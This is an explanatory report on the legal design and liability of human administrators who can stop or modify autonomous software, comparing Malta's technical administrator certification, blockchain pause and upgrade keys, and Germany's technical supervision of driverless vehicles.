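# Human administrators who can stop and modify autonomous software: design, accountability and liability

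## What a technical administrator is and what the role can do

A technical administrator is a person or firm formally appointed to intervene in autonomous software, meaning software that takes actions affecting other people without anyone approving each one. The title comes from Malta's *Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act, 2018*, which requires an administrator for software that the state certifies. Elsewhere, people with other titles fill the role, including remote supervisors who watch driverless cars, compliance staff who can cut off a trading algorithm, and groups of key-holders who can pause a blockchain application. Lawyers and engineers disagree about who should hold this power, how far it should reach, and who should pay when the holder acts badly or too late.

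A home insurer might use software that reads each claim, checks it against the policy and pays it without an employee's approval. The software settles about 25 claims an hour, day and night, at an average of 1,000 euros. One Friday evening, a supplier changes the format of its repair-cost list. The software misreads the new figures and pays twice what the policy allows on every claim, so the insurer loses 25,000 euros an hour. One employee has the login that can stop the software. She is at home and has received an alert on her phone, but she does not yet know whether it is right. Nearly all the claimants have real losses, and some need the money that night for a hotel room.

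### Power, duty and liability

Calling an administrator "responsible" for the software can refer to three different facts about her position. Her intervention power is what she can do, technically and legally, to the running system. A duty to intervene is a legal obligation to use that power when stated conditions arise. Liability determines who pays or is punished afterwards.

Any of these can exist without the others. If her contract never mentions the login, she can stop the payments but breaks no obligation by being unreachable. If her job description tells her to supervise payments but the software's supplier keeps the only working login, she has a duty she cannot perform. If she stops everything until Monday, the insurer may owe compensation to claimants it paid late, even though she had the right to act.

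Official texts also blur these distinctions. The Maltese Act calls for built-in features that "enable" the administrator to intervene, but the regulator's consultation draft, *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (Malta Digital Innovation Authority, 2019), calls the same provision a "duty to intervene". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds a different gap in the European Union's AI Act, which obliges providers of high-risk systems to build in a means of stopping them but leaves open who may order the stop and on what evidence.

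Several kinds of liability can arise from the same incident, and they can fall on different parties. Under negligence, someone who failed to take reasonable care pays for the resulting harm, so a court might ask what a careful employee would have done on seeing an alert. Strict liability requires payment whether or not anyone was at fault. Product liability makes the manufacturer of a defective product compensate people for injury or damage caused by the defect, so the firm that wrote the software could be liable. Regulatory penalties are fines and licence restrictions that an authority imposes for a breach of its rules, even if nobody lost money. Criminal liability applies to conduct that the state prosecutes as an offence, and it usually requires a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness.

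### In the loop and on the loop

The insurer could have avoided its Friday problem by requiring a clerk to approve every payment. Engineers call this a human in the loop, meaning the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The same software can use both, for instance if a clerk approves claims above 10,000 euros and the employee only watches the totals for the rest.

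People use "in the loop" differently, which matters when they argue about blame. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, whose work Perez discusses, count a person as in the loop if she can intervene in an individual decision. Their definition includes some supervisors whom engineers would call "on the loop" because they could have intervened in a decision but it didn't require their approval.

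A technical administrator normally works "on the loop", supervising the software and intervening when needed, because approving every action would defeat the purpose of automating. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that intervention should be an exception, since people who live with many automated processes will have neither the capacity nor the time to control each one continuously. He adds that if users have to intervene repeatedly, the organisation would do better to replace or reconfigure the system.

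### Smart contracts and the keys to them

Much of the practical experience with intervention comes from blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger kept in identical copies on many computers, all of which check that new entries follow its rules. A smart contract is a program on such a ledger that carries out transactions automatically when its conditions are met. An insurer could write flight-delay cover as a smart contract that holds the premiums, reads arrival times from a data feed and pays every passenger whose plane lands more than three hours late. Nobody at the insurer could then withhold a payment unless the programmers had written a function for doing so and reserved it for a particular cryptographic key, a secret number used to sign commands.

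If a single key controls the administrator's powers, a thief who copies it gains those powers. Designers therefore often use a multisig, an account or control that works only when a set number of named key-holders sign, for example nine of twelve. The drawback is that nine people must be available to sign. Another common safeguard is the timelock, a mandatory delay between when a change is approved and when it takes effect, which gives users time to read the change and withdraw their money if they dislike it. A delay of several days would make an emergency pause useless, so designers commonly apply the timelock to upgrades and let pauses take effect immediately.

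The code of a smart contract does not change once it is on the ledger, so upgrades need a workaround. *DeFeed* (2025), a paper on data feeds for connected vehicles, describes the proxy pattern, which splits the program into two contracts. The proxy contract holds the stored data, the balance, and the address of a second contract that contains the logic. Users send requests to the proxy, which passes them to the logic contract for computation and returns the result. To upgrade the program, the key-holders deploy a new logic contract and give the proxy its address. Users keep using the same proxy and may not notice the change.

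### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

An administrator may be able to stop the software, freeze one account or function, override one decision, reconfigure limits or permissions, rewrite the code or replace the model, or restore an earlier state. These powers are listed by how much discretion they give the administrator, starting with the least. They can also be ranked by how disruptive they are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes graded steps from throttling an AI agent to terminating it. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) treats breadth as a separate scale, from a whole network down to a single account. For example, halting a network affects every user but gives the administrator no say in who ends up with the money.

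A stop only prevents further action. In a smart contract, it is usually a pause function. Once the key-holder calls it, the contract rejects the transactions that the pause covers. Whole networks can halt too, as BNB Chain did in October 2022 over an exploit that Elem and Talmon put at 570 million dollars. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as a browser or a payment account. Perez explains that the model only produces output requesting an action, and a conventional program, which holds the necessary passwords and digital keys, carries out the request. Revoking those credentials or cutting the connection blocks that route, whatever the model produces next. At the insurer, the employee would withdraw the software's access to the bank account.

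To freeze a single account or function, an administrator must choose which one. Tether, which issues a token meant to stay worth one dollar, has frozen $182 million of its tokens in a case connected with PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company. The administrator of a lending contract can switch off a single feature, such as the forced sale of borrowers' collateral, while deposits and repayments continue. An agent's administrator can remove one tool and leave the rest, so that claims software can still read files and draft letters but cannot make payments.

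An override lets the holder replace the software's result with their own in a single case. In Herrmann's example, a warehouse system decides to reorder goods, and a person reviews the order and adjusts its quantity or timing before it goes out. Overrides can work the same way for AI agents, as long as the decision is held before it takes effect. A smart contract typically decides and executes in one step, so an author who wants overrides must build in a waiting period or a special function for the key-holder.

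Reconfiguring the software changes how it handles future cases. In November 2022, the lending application Solend stopped new loans against a token called USDH by cutting the amount users could borrow against it to zero. The administrator of an AI agent might lower its spending limit or require approval above a certain sum. Herrmann distinguishes reconfigurations, which stay in place, from interventions, which end after a set time or event. The automated system then takes over again without anyone having to remember to switch it back. The insurer's employee could intervene by capping every payment at 1,000 euros until Monday morning, which would reduce the loss and still leave claimants with money for the weekend.

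An administrator who can rewrite the code also has the weaker powers, because new code can add a freeze or an override. On a blockchain, a proxy contract holds the money and runs the code of whatever logic contract its stored address points to, so anyone who can change that address can in effect spend the money. The comparable step for an AI agent is to retrain or replace the model. The administrator then knows less about the result than a programmer does about new code, and has to rely on tests, because nobody can predict a model's behaviour by reading its parameters.

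Restoring an earlier state is the most far-reaching power, because it can take back what people already have. It can be narrow or affect a whole network. Elem and Talmon list a case in which the multisig of StakeWise, a blockchain application, burned tokens and issued others in a targeted remedy worth 20.7 million dollars. After a thief drained The DAO, an investment fund in the form of a smart contract, in 2016, much of the Ethereum community agreed to run an altered version of the network's ledger.

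An AI agent's operator can restore files or a database if it kept a backup, though Perez notes that many deployed agents lack such rollback. A backup cannot undo effects outside the system, such as a sent email, and Perez describes unwinding a completed trade as slow, costly and incomplete. The insurer faces the same limit on Saturday morning. It can correct its own record of each claim, but the surplus is in the claimants' accounts and it has to ask for the money back.

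### The emergency stop and the missing safe state

Machine safety has the most exact account of what a stop should do. The international standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) requires that a single human action be enough to start an emergency stop. The stop must always be available and must override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. It must end hazardous movement without creating new hazards, which may mean cutting the power at once or only after a controlled slowdown. The standard allows emergency stops only as a supplement to guards and other safeguards.

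The clause that matters most for software requires the designer to ensure that the person deciding whether to press the button need not consider the effects. This is reasonable for machines that are safe when stopped, such as a saw or a conveyor belt. ISO exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and much autonomous software resembles them.

Perez shows that the assumption weakens even in examples that don't involve software. An escalator at rest is safe, but a sudden halt can injure the people on it. A chemical plant that halts abruptly may release heat and pressure that the running process controlled, so trained operators shut it down in a fixed order. Halting one train affects others on the line, so drivers and controllers must coordinate. AI agents combine these difficulties. A halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent to other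 systems, and the developer, the operator and the infrastructure company can each stop only part of the system.

Smaller systems have the same problem. Stopping the insurer's software does harm too, because nobody's claims get paid. A paused lending contract may prevent borrowers from repaying while the value of their collateral falls, and some of them could lose that collateral when the contract resumes. The rule against automatic restarts also conflicts with ordinary practice, since operators commonly configure server software to restart after a crash. If the employee only kills the process, the software may be paying claims again within seconds.

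Designers can create a safe state for a system that doesn't naturally have one, but they must do so in advance. The insurer might prepare a mode in which the software sends each accepted claimant 300 euros and queues the rest for a person to review. If the button switched the software to that mode, the employee could press it on suspicion alone, much as a factory worker does. Otherwise, she has to weigh a claimant's need for a hotel room against a possible loss of 25,000 euros an hour, based on an alert that may be wrong.

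### Five views of who should hold the power

There are five competing views on how to arrange these powers and the liability that goes with them. The first, found in Malta's statute, is a named administrator with a duty to act. Rules for driverless vehicles and high-risk AI rely on a supervisor with narrow powers. Some blockchain networks elect a security council, a small group that holds emergency powers through a multisig. Others prefer immutable software, which not even its developers can alter or stop. The fifth view puts liability mainly on the companies that build and run the software, rather than on the individual overseer.

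## A named administrator with a duty to act, as in Malta's law

A customer whose bank transfer goes astray can complain to the bank, and a court can order the bank to pay. A smart contract may have no company behind it, and the people who wrote it may be anonymous. The owners of the computers that run it never agreed to look after its users. A judge who sides with a user must address the order to somebody, who needs a working key to carry it out. Supporters of a named administrator want one person whom users and courts can find and who has the power and the duty to act.

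Naming the administrator in advance also helps in an emergency. When several people can each stop part of a system, each may assume that another is dealing with the problem. A registered administrator with a legal duty to act has no such excuse, and everyone else knows whom to call. Perez criticised the European Union's AI Act for leaving open who may order a stop, whereas Malta's scheme requires the owner to name an administrator before the software is certified. An auditor can also test the controls before anything goes wrong, which is useful because an unused stop function can fail unnoticed when passwords expire or programmers change the surrounding code.

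### How software gets a certificate

Malta's parliament passed the Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act on 4 July 2018. It came into force on 1 November, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *Virtual Financial Asset Act and Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act* (2018). A companion law, the Government of Malta's *Malta Digital Innovation Authority Act, 2018* (the Authority Act), set up the regulator, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA). The scheme covers distributed-ledger software (shared databases such as blockchains), smart contracts, and any other technology the minister designates.

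Certification is voluntary. An owner or developer may ask the MDIA to certify software for particular purposes or features, and the certificate covers only those. The holder must display it on the software where users can read it. It is in effect a quality mark, and developers will seek it if they expect it to attract customers. A team planning to steal its users' deposits has no reason to submit to scrutiny, so the scheme is likely to miss some of the software whose users most need protection.

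An applicant needs a report from a systems auditor who is independent of everyone who owns, operates or administers the software. The auditor confirms that the software has its declared features. Under article 8(4)(b), the auditor also confirms that any powers given to the technical administrator, the regulator or the software itself "exist as stated and operate as intended". For a smart contract with a pause function, this could mean triggering the pause on a test copy and checking that deposits stop. If the software is too complex for a full review, the MDIA may accept a high-level one, but the certificate must disclose this.

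Article 8(4)(c) requires a registered technical administrator "in office at all times", and article 8(4)(d)(iii) requires built-in features that let the administrator intervene. Either a material cause of loss to any user or a material breach of law triggers this power. The Act does not define how large a loss must be to count as material. It takes its definition of a user from the Authority Act, which includes anyone who takes part in the system, even an owner. If the insurer's claims software held a certificate, the insurer would count as a user losing money on Friday night. So would a claimant who could not pay for a hotel because the administrator had stopped all payments. The Act does not rank these losses, so the administrator has to weigh them.

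An intervention is meant to deal with the cause of a problem and prevent it from recurring. A pause alone cannot do that, because the fault remains when the software resumes. If the software must meet legal requirements that are likely to change, the administrator must also show that it can change its parameters or functions. An example would be a flight-delay contract that pays a sum fixed by law. These provisions favour stronger powers, such as reconfiguring or rewriting the software, although the Act leaves the exact set to the MDIA's guidelines and the conditions of each certificate.

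Article 8(4)(e) requires the owner to describe the software's purposes, limits and terms in English, and the description prevails if it conflicts with the code. Suppose the terms of the flight-delay contract promise payment after three hours, and the programmer typed four by mistake. A passenger who lands three and a half hours late has a claim, but the code will not pay, so someone has to correct it or send the money separately. The English text gives the administrator a standard for recognising a fault, which the code alone cannot provide.

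### Who can become an administrator

The administrator may be an individual or a firm and takes on the role by written agreement with the applicant, developer or owner. Registration lasts two years. Under the Act, the MDIA must find the candidate "fit and proper", a test of honesty and competence that regulators commonly apply to company directors. If the candidate is a firm, its managers and anyone with more than 25 per cent of the voting shares must also pass the test. In its draft *Technical Administrator Guidelines*, the MDIA (2018) added that candidates should have relevant qualifications and experience, know the applicable law and keep up their training. Under the Authority Act, the candidate must prove all this.

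A firm can do the work through its own staff or through delegates whom the MDIA approves, and in either case the register must name the individual who will provide the service. Article 9(7) also permits a provider to work "through technology systems", and the naming rule does not cover that method. A firm could therefore install a monitoring program that pauses a smart contract whenever withdrawals exceed a limit. This may be the only way to react within seconds, but the user would be relying on a second piece of autonomous software, provided in a firm's name.

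The draft guidelines explain that being in office at all times means an administrator who is unavailable must hand over to a replacement who is also registered and knows the system. At the insurer, the employee with the only login would need a registered colleague to cover for her. Neither the Act nor the draft sets a response time, so an administrator could be in office throughout and still not see the alert until Saturday morning, after 12 hours of losses.

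The administrator is less independent than the auditor. Under the draft, the applicant and the administrator should not be the same person, but the administrator may be an employee of the organisation that runs the software, which may lose revenue whenever the administrator stops it. The draft offers some protection. An administrator who resigns or loses the appointment must tell the MDIA immediately, and remains responsible until the notice is filed, so the regulator can ask what happened. However, a firm could still appoint an administrator who would defer to it from the start.

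### Intervening, reporting and the regulator as backup

The Act does not expressly impose a duty to intervene, but under the 2018 draft guidelines the administrator "is required to intervene in an effective manner". The Act defines itself as including the guidelines issued under it, so this duty would carry legal weight if the final guidelines included it.

After any intervention, the administrator must inform the MDIA immediately and be able to supply logs and an audit trail. The draft also requires a report if the software no longer matches its certificate, or if anything restricts the administrator's ability to do the job, such as the owner withdrawing the administrator's login. The auditor and the regulator can check the logs for interventions that favoured the owner and for faults the administrator saw but was slow to act on.

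Changes to certified software follow a slower procedure. Under article 12 of the Act, the certificate holder has 30 days to report a material change, which includes any alteration to audited code, to users' rights or to the administrator's powers. The administrator must review the change and confirm that the original declaration about the software still holds. The draft guidelines also require the MDIA's advance approval, unless a registered auditor confirms that the change does not affect the last audit opinion.

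These rules could obstruct an emergency repair. An administrator who finds a bug can use an existing pause function without altering any code, but replacing the faulty logic contract alters audited code, and the draft contains no exception for emergencies. Read literally, it requires the administrator to stop the software, keep it stopped, and wait for an auditor or the regulator before repairing it. This prevents a hurried patch from adding a new fault, but it prolongs any harm caused by the stoppage, such as the harm to the insurer's claimants.

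If the administrator fails to act and has no justification, the Act provides for the MDIA to step in. Where the threat is serious, the Authority Act lets the MDIA order someone to stop a harmful act immediately. This interim order can last up to three months and be renewed for three more, but it works only if the recipient is able to carry it out. The MDIA's general power to demand information does not extend to cryptographic keys that a person owns, or to confidential source code of commercial value. It can therefore normally take over a smart contract only if the developers have given it a key or function of its own.

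Such a key would give users a second safeguard, and the auditor would have to confirm that it worked. But it would also be another key that thieves could steal, and regulatory staff would have to understand the software well enough to use the key during an incident. Some users choose blockchain applications because no government office can interfere with them, so developers who wanted to attract those users would have good reason to avoid the certificate.

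### Certificates for software that nobody can stop

Some software covered by the Act, such as a public blockchain, cannot easily have an administrator with real power, because anyone may join and no single participant can halt it. Article 8(5) therefore allows a conditional certificate for such networks, and for systems already running or close to completion when the Act took effect, if an auditor confirms that technical obstacles prevent quick compliance. The applicant and the MDIA agree how and by when to remove the obstacles, and an auditor later confirms that the work is complete.

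On 26 September, five weeks before the Act came into force, the MDIA (2018) consulted on amendments that included the administrator's role. Its draft guidelines of the following week reflected those proposals and contained a much broader concession. Where a power to intervene is not "technically feasible or justifiable", the MDIA may certify the software without one. The certificate must state which requirements the software does not meet, and the applicant must disclose the limitation in its terms of service. The MDIA also states this waiver as its own position on its website.

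Unlike the conditional certificate, the waiver has no deadline for adding the missing power. The word "justifiable" extends it beyond cases where adding the power is technically impossible. A developer who could easily add a pause key might argue that the risk of theft outweighs the benefit, which is the central argument for immutable software. The Authority Act may provide a legal basis for the waiver, since it allows the regulator to set reduced requirements for defined circumstances through a binding instrument. It is debatable whether a general statement in guidelines meets that test.

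The waiver is reasonable because developers of unstoppable software would otherwise stay outside the scheme, and their users would go without the independent audit, binding English description and warning that it provides. But the waiver also replaces protection with a warning in the cases where mistakes are hardest to reverse. Users who see an official certificate may never open the terms of service, and may assume that someone can help if things go wrong.

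The waiver covers the power to intervene, but an administrator must still be in office. A system with the waiver would therefore have a registered person who can watch it, report on it and confirm changes to it, but cannot stop it. A user with a frozen balance could contact that person but may get little other help.

### What an administrator stands to lose

The 2018 Act protects the resident agent from personal liability, but not the technical administrator. Applicants from abroad must appoint a resident agent in Malta to deal with the authorities and accept court papers on their behalf. Under Article 16(2), the agent is not personally liable if the applicant breaks the law or files misleading documents. The protection ends if the agent has accepted liability in writing, or has wilfully or recklessly made a false declaration. Article 16(3) also frees the agent from legal costs in cases brought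 against the agent as the applicant's representative.

No equivalent clause protects the technical administrator, and none makes the administrator compensate users for a failure to act. Parliament wrote an immunity for the resident agent, which suggests that it would have written one for the administrator if it had intended to. Article 4 supports that reading, because it lets other laws apply unless a provision expressly excludes them. An injured user would therefore have to rely on the ordinary law of contract and negligence.

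Article 11 would help such a user to some extent, because it requires service providers to act with "due skill, care and diligence" and pay due regard to their customers' interests. But it is unclear whether the user is a customer. The administrator's contract is with the owner of the software, who pays the fee, and someone who deposited money in a smart contract may never have dealt with the administrator. Article 10(6) makes registered providers fiduciaries, who must put another's interests before their own, but only for information that customers give them. It does not make the administrator a trustee of users' money.

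A successful claim might also recover very little, because the administrator might be unable to pay. A freelance administrator could oversee a contract holding five million euros for a modest monthly fee. The Authority Act allows the MDIA to ask an applicant for financial safeguards, but the 2018 Act sets no minimum insurance or capital for administrators.

The MDIA can suspend or revoke a registration if the holder is no longer fit and proper or has broken the rules, normally after at least 25 days' warning. The draft guidelines would allow immediate revocation if an administrator, through malice or gross negligence, fails to report serious software failures. Under the Authority Act, administrative fines can reach 350,000 euros for each infringement, 12,000 euros for each day it continues, or both. For a business whose breach has especially significant effects on consumers or competitors,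 the maximum can rise to 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

Criminal penalties apply mainly to obstruction, and they do not compensate users who lose money. Anyone who ignores the MDIA's investigative demands, destroys records it has requested or knowingly gives it false information faces a fine of up to 12,000 euros, three months in prison, or both. An administrator who alters the log to conceal a late intervention could therefore face a heavier penalty than one who admits the delay.

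If a company commits an infringement, the people who manage it can also be held liable under article 43 of the Authority Act if they consented to the breach or were grossly negligent. This would cover the directors of a firm that works as a technical administrator. It probably does not make a hired technical administrator liable for a client company's breaches, because the 2018 Act excludes technical administrators from its definition of a company's "administrator". However, the Authority Act does not define the word, so this is uncertain.

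Under article 8(8), if no organisation holds the software, the MDIA issues the certificate to the technical administrator, and also to the applicant on request. Certificate holders have to report changes and keep the certificate valid. For a leaderless blockchain application, the administrator may be the only person in Malta whom the regulator can hold to those duties. This gives the authorities the identifiable person that the scheme is meant to provide, but it may burden someone who didn't write the software and earns little from it.

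### The extension to AI

In October 2019, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority published draft guidelines extending certification to AI, as part of what it called the world's first national AI certification programme. The draft covers software whose logic depends on underlying data and which can, for instance, learn, plan or make predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The many qualifying techniques include neural networks, expert systems built from hand-written rules, and simple statistical methods for sorting data into groups. The insurer's claims software would probably qualify. Certification remained voluntary, although the authority could refuse to certify software that did not satisfy Malta's ethical framework for AI.

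The draft divides an application into two stages. The MDIA first examines the applicant, the proposed administrator and a "blueprint" describing how the software should behave. If satisfied, it issues a letter of intent listing anything the applicant still has to fix. The systems auditor carries out the audit only after that letter is issued, and the MDIA grants or refuses the certificate based on the auditor's report. The auditor must examine the software's "failure modes", a term that does not appear in the 2018 Act's list of what an auditor reviews.

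The auditor's confirmation covers less when the software is an AI model. An auditor can verify that the administrator's command cuts off the insurer's software from the bank account, but can check the model's own behaviour against the blueprint only through sample tests. The rule that the English description prevails may therefore matter more for AI than for smart contracts, whose code a user could read.

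It is less clear how far the AI programme went. *How MDIA's certification can give you peace of mind about your technology*, a promotional article from MaltaCEOs, describes the programme as available to developers. But the MDIA's *FAQ*, as of June 2026, lists only distributed-ledger software, smart contracts and whatever the minister may designate in future, and does not say that AI can qualify.

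### The scheme in 2026

In September 2026, the MDIA's *Technical Administrators* page still listed technical administration as a recognised service and referred to fee rules from 2023. Neither the page nor the FAQ gave the number of registered administrators, certified systems or interventions. Those figures would show whether developers value the certificate and whether any administrator has used the power to prevent a loss. Without them, the case for Malta's approach rests on its design. Because of the waiver, it is also unclear how many certified systems have the main safeguard.

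A legal notice amended the 2018 Act in 2020, according to the Government of Malta. By June 2024, the Government of Malta's *Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services (ITAS) Certification Regulations* (2024) also set separate certification rules under the Authority Act. The MDIA's *Technical Expert Natural Person Guidelines* (2025) take their definition of a service provider from those regulations instead of the 2018 Act. An owner seeking a certificate today would have to start with the regulations, and could not assume that every clause of the 2018 Act still applies unchanged.

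The 2025 guidelines create a different role, that of technical expert. The MDIA recognises an individual as a technical expert for up to three years to carry out tasks in its programmes. Candidates can qualify through a degree, an auditing certificate or five years of proven experience. The guidelines define the role by expertise and by tasks the MDIA will identify from time to time, whereas the 2018 Act tied the technical administrator to one running system and the power to change it.

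According to Mondaq's *Malta Implements National Framework For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), new regulations in September 2026 gave the MDIA a much larger job, enforcing the European Union's cybersecurity rules for hardware and software products. Those rules are compulsory and put the main duties on manufacturers. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must generally give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, far above the usual ceiling of 350,000 euros for each infringement under the Authority Act.

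## A supervisor with narrow powers, as in driverless vehicles and high-risk AI

Malta expects its administrator to deal with the cause of a fault, which can mean rewriting code that controls other people's money. Other lawmakers have chosen a supervisor who can stop the system or approve an action it proposes but cannot change how it works. Germany has defined this role in detail for driverless vehicles. The European Union has related rules for self-driving machinery and for high-risk AI, a legal category that includes software for hiring, credit checks and policing.

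A supervisor with narrow powers can do little damage. If she stops a driverless shuttle by mistake, the passengers arrive late, but the shuttle can continue once she has checked it. A thief who steals her login has the same limited powers, although one who could stop a whole fleet at once would block many streets. By contrast, a dishonest administrator who can replace a smart contract's code can take all the money in it.

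Supervising software also takes less skill than repairing it. A supervisor may have to judge whether the lane ahead is clear, which most people with a driving licence can do, whereas finding out why a neural network mistook a lorry for a bridge takes specialists and possibly weeks. Because nobody in the control room can alter the software, the regulator knows that the supervisors have not changed the version it tested. In Malta, by contrast, repairing certified software can require another audit.

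The system also stays autonomous. The supervisor steps in only occasionally, so one person can look after several vehicles. If she had to steer, every moving vehicle would need its own remote driver. German law treats a person who steers from a remote workstation as the vehicle's driver and has separate rules for remote driving.

These arguments assume that the system is safe once it stops. A shuttle at the kerb with its hazard lights on usually is, but one that stops in a tunnel or outside a fire station may not be.

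### Who may supervise a driverless vehicle in Germany

Germany has rules for vehicles that need no driver within an approved operating area, such as a shuttle on a fixed network of streets. The Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021 added them as §§ 1d to 1l of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), the Road Traffic Act. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance usually shortened to AFGBV, contains the details.

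The supervisor's German title is *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervision. § 1d(3) of the Act defines the supervisor as the natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and release manoeuvres for it, so a company cannot hold the role. The vehicle's keeper, meaning the person or firm that runs it at its own expense, either does the job or appoints someone else. The keeper must also provide suitable rooms and computer systems.

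The qualifications are demanding for a role with so few powers. Under § 14 of the ordinance, the supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. She must also complete the manufacturer's training course and hold a driving licence for that class of vehicle. The authority checks her criminal record and her entries in the driving registers, and more than three penalty points disqualify her.

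The supervisor may use assistants if the keeper consents. Assistants need no degree, but they must have at least three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade and take the manufacturer's training at least once a year. The training ends with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. Assistants who release manoeuvres also need the right driving licence. A control room could therefore employ one engineer and several former bus drivers, but the engineer would still hold the statutory duties.

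### From an alert to a restart

Suppose a removal van is blocking a shuttle's lane, and the shuttle can pass only by crossing a solid white line, which traffic law forbids. The Road Traffic Act requires the shuttle to enter a "minimal-risk state" by stopping in the safest possible place and switching on its hazard lights. The shuttle must then propose a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line, and send the supervisor enough data to decide whether to approve it.

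The supervisor has to assess the proposed manoeuvre and release it if it would not endanger traffic and the data allow her to judge the situation. Once she releases it, the shuttle does the driving. The government's original bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), would have required her to release the manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle displayed it and the data allowed an assessment. The wording now in force adds the duty to assess the manoeuvre and the condition about danger, so a court has more reason to examine her judgement after a crash.

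If the vehicle cannot handle a situation by itself for another reason, the Act also accepts a design in which the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre. The vehicle must request one from her in good time, and it checks the manoeuvre before carrying it out itself. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the vehicle must refuse it and go into the minimal-risk state. A tired or malicious supervisor therefore cannot order the vehicle into a crowd if its sensors detect the crowd.

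The power to stop the vehicle is less conditional, since the supervisor and any passenger must each be able to deactivate it at any time. The vehicle then brings itself to the minimal-risk state. The bill had given this power to the supervisor alone. She must deactivate the vehicle without delay when it signals that this is necessary, and it must signal early enough for her to respond. It must also notify her immediately if any of its functions deteriorate.

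The vehicle must stop without waiting for the supervisor if it reaches the limits of what it can handle, develops a fault that affects its driving, or comes to the edge of its operating area. It must also stop if the radio link fails or an intruder gains access to the link. After any of these stops, the supervisor must immediately contact the passengers and take any steps needed to secure the traffic around them.

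Before the vehicle can restart, the ordinance requires the supervisor to investigate what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary, and to document the result. If a defect caused the stop, she must take over the driving manually until someone has fixed it permanently. This restriction on restarting resembles the machine safety rule that resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, it must leave the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored driving data.

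### Why nobody has to watch all the time

A vehicle qualifies as autonomous under German law only if it can drive in its operating area without permanent monitoring. The manufacturer must declare that it can, and the federal motor authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), checks the technical case before granting an operating permit. The supervisor can therefore wait for alerts. Neither the Act nor § 14 of the ordinance limits how many vehicles one person may supervise.

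A vehicle on a test permit, by contrast, must be monitored constantly by a supervisor who is physically present, because the manufacturer has not yet shown that the vehicle can operate without one. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, wants the government to allow tests with nobody on board, arguing that passengers behave differently when there is no attendant.

The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle without waiting for a signal from it, but her duties mostly begin with one. If a camera fault makes the shuttle fail to detect cyclists and the shuttle does not detect the fault, it will send no alert. § 1f of the Act imposes no express duty on her to look for faults, so she could do her job perfectly without ever looking at her screen. If she happened to see a near miss there and did nothing, an injured cyclist might still accuse her of negligence under general law.

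The scheme therefore depends on the vehicle detecting its own failures. The ordinance supports this by requiring the keeper to check the brakes, steering, sensors and other safety systems every day before service and to carry out a full inspection every 90 days. These checks are good at finding a dirty lens or a worn brake, but they could all miss a flaw in how the software interprets a clear picture. Constant watching would offer some protection against such flaws, but only if a person can stay attentive for hours and react within a second or two, which is doubtful.

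The keeper must also prove that supervisors can deactivate vehicles and release manoeuvres "at any time" throughout the operating area. If they no longer can, the authority must revoke its approval of the area. But mobile networks drop out, and Bitkom points out that even a robust system briefly loses its connection when it switches networks. Bitkom wants the law to accept suitable backup systems as meeting the requirement. That seems sensible for interruptions too short to matter, but someone would still have to decide how many seconds without a supervisor are acceptable.

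### Who pays after a crash in Germany

A victim would turn first to the vehicle's keeper. Under § 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper is strictly liable for injury and damage that the vehicle causes in operation, whether or not it had a driver, except in cases of force majeure. Parliament could therefore fit driverless vehicles into existing law with a few amendments.

Strict liability does not normally apply to vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres an hour, an exemption that would have covered slow shuttles. The bill in the Deutscher Bundestag removed this exemption for vehicles while they are driving autonomously. Another amendment extended to autonomous operation the higher liability limits that already applied to automated driving functions. The maximum is 10 million euros for deaths and injuries in one accident and 2 million for property damage, twice the ordinary amounts.

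German law presumes that a driver involved in an accident was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, but a driverless vehicle has no driver, so someone who sued the supervisor would probably have to prove that she was careless. The bill required the keeper to take out liability insurance that covers the supervisor. The keeper cannot register the vehicle without motor liability insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. The supervisor is therefore unlikely to be ruined financially by a badly judged manoeuvre, although the insurance would not protect her from criminal prosecution. The bill also allowed fines for breaches of ordinances that set out supervisors' duties.

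The manufacturer is liable for defects under product liability law, which matters most when the keeper's insurer seeks to recover what it has paid out. The Road Traffic Act adds duties that could help the insurer prove its case. The manufacturer must assess the vehicle's risks, show that it is secure against attack, train the people who operate it, and give a binding declaration that it meets the technical requirements. A shuttle that keeps driving after losing its radio link would contradict that declaration.

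Victims also need evidence, and the only person watching may have been in a control room 50 kilometres away. The Act requires the keeper to store the vehicle's position and speed, the times of deactivations and of manoeuvres the supervisor approved, the delay on the radio link, and commands sent from outside. An injured person can demand the data needed for a claim. These records could show whether the supervisor received an alert and how quickly she responded. Bitkom complains that the ordinance does not specify how long operators must keep the data, and suggests requiring a device that records the moments around an accident.

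Most of the running cost falls on the keeper. The bill estimates annual running costs of 10.5 million euros for all commercial keepers together and 300,000 euros for manufacturers. According to the bill, private individuals were not expected to keep such vehicles in the foreseeable future, and a family could hardly employ an engineer to supervise one.

### The request to let a company hold the role

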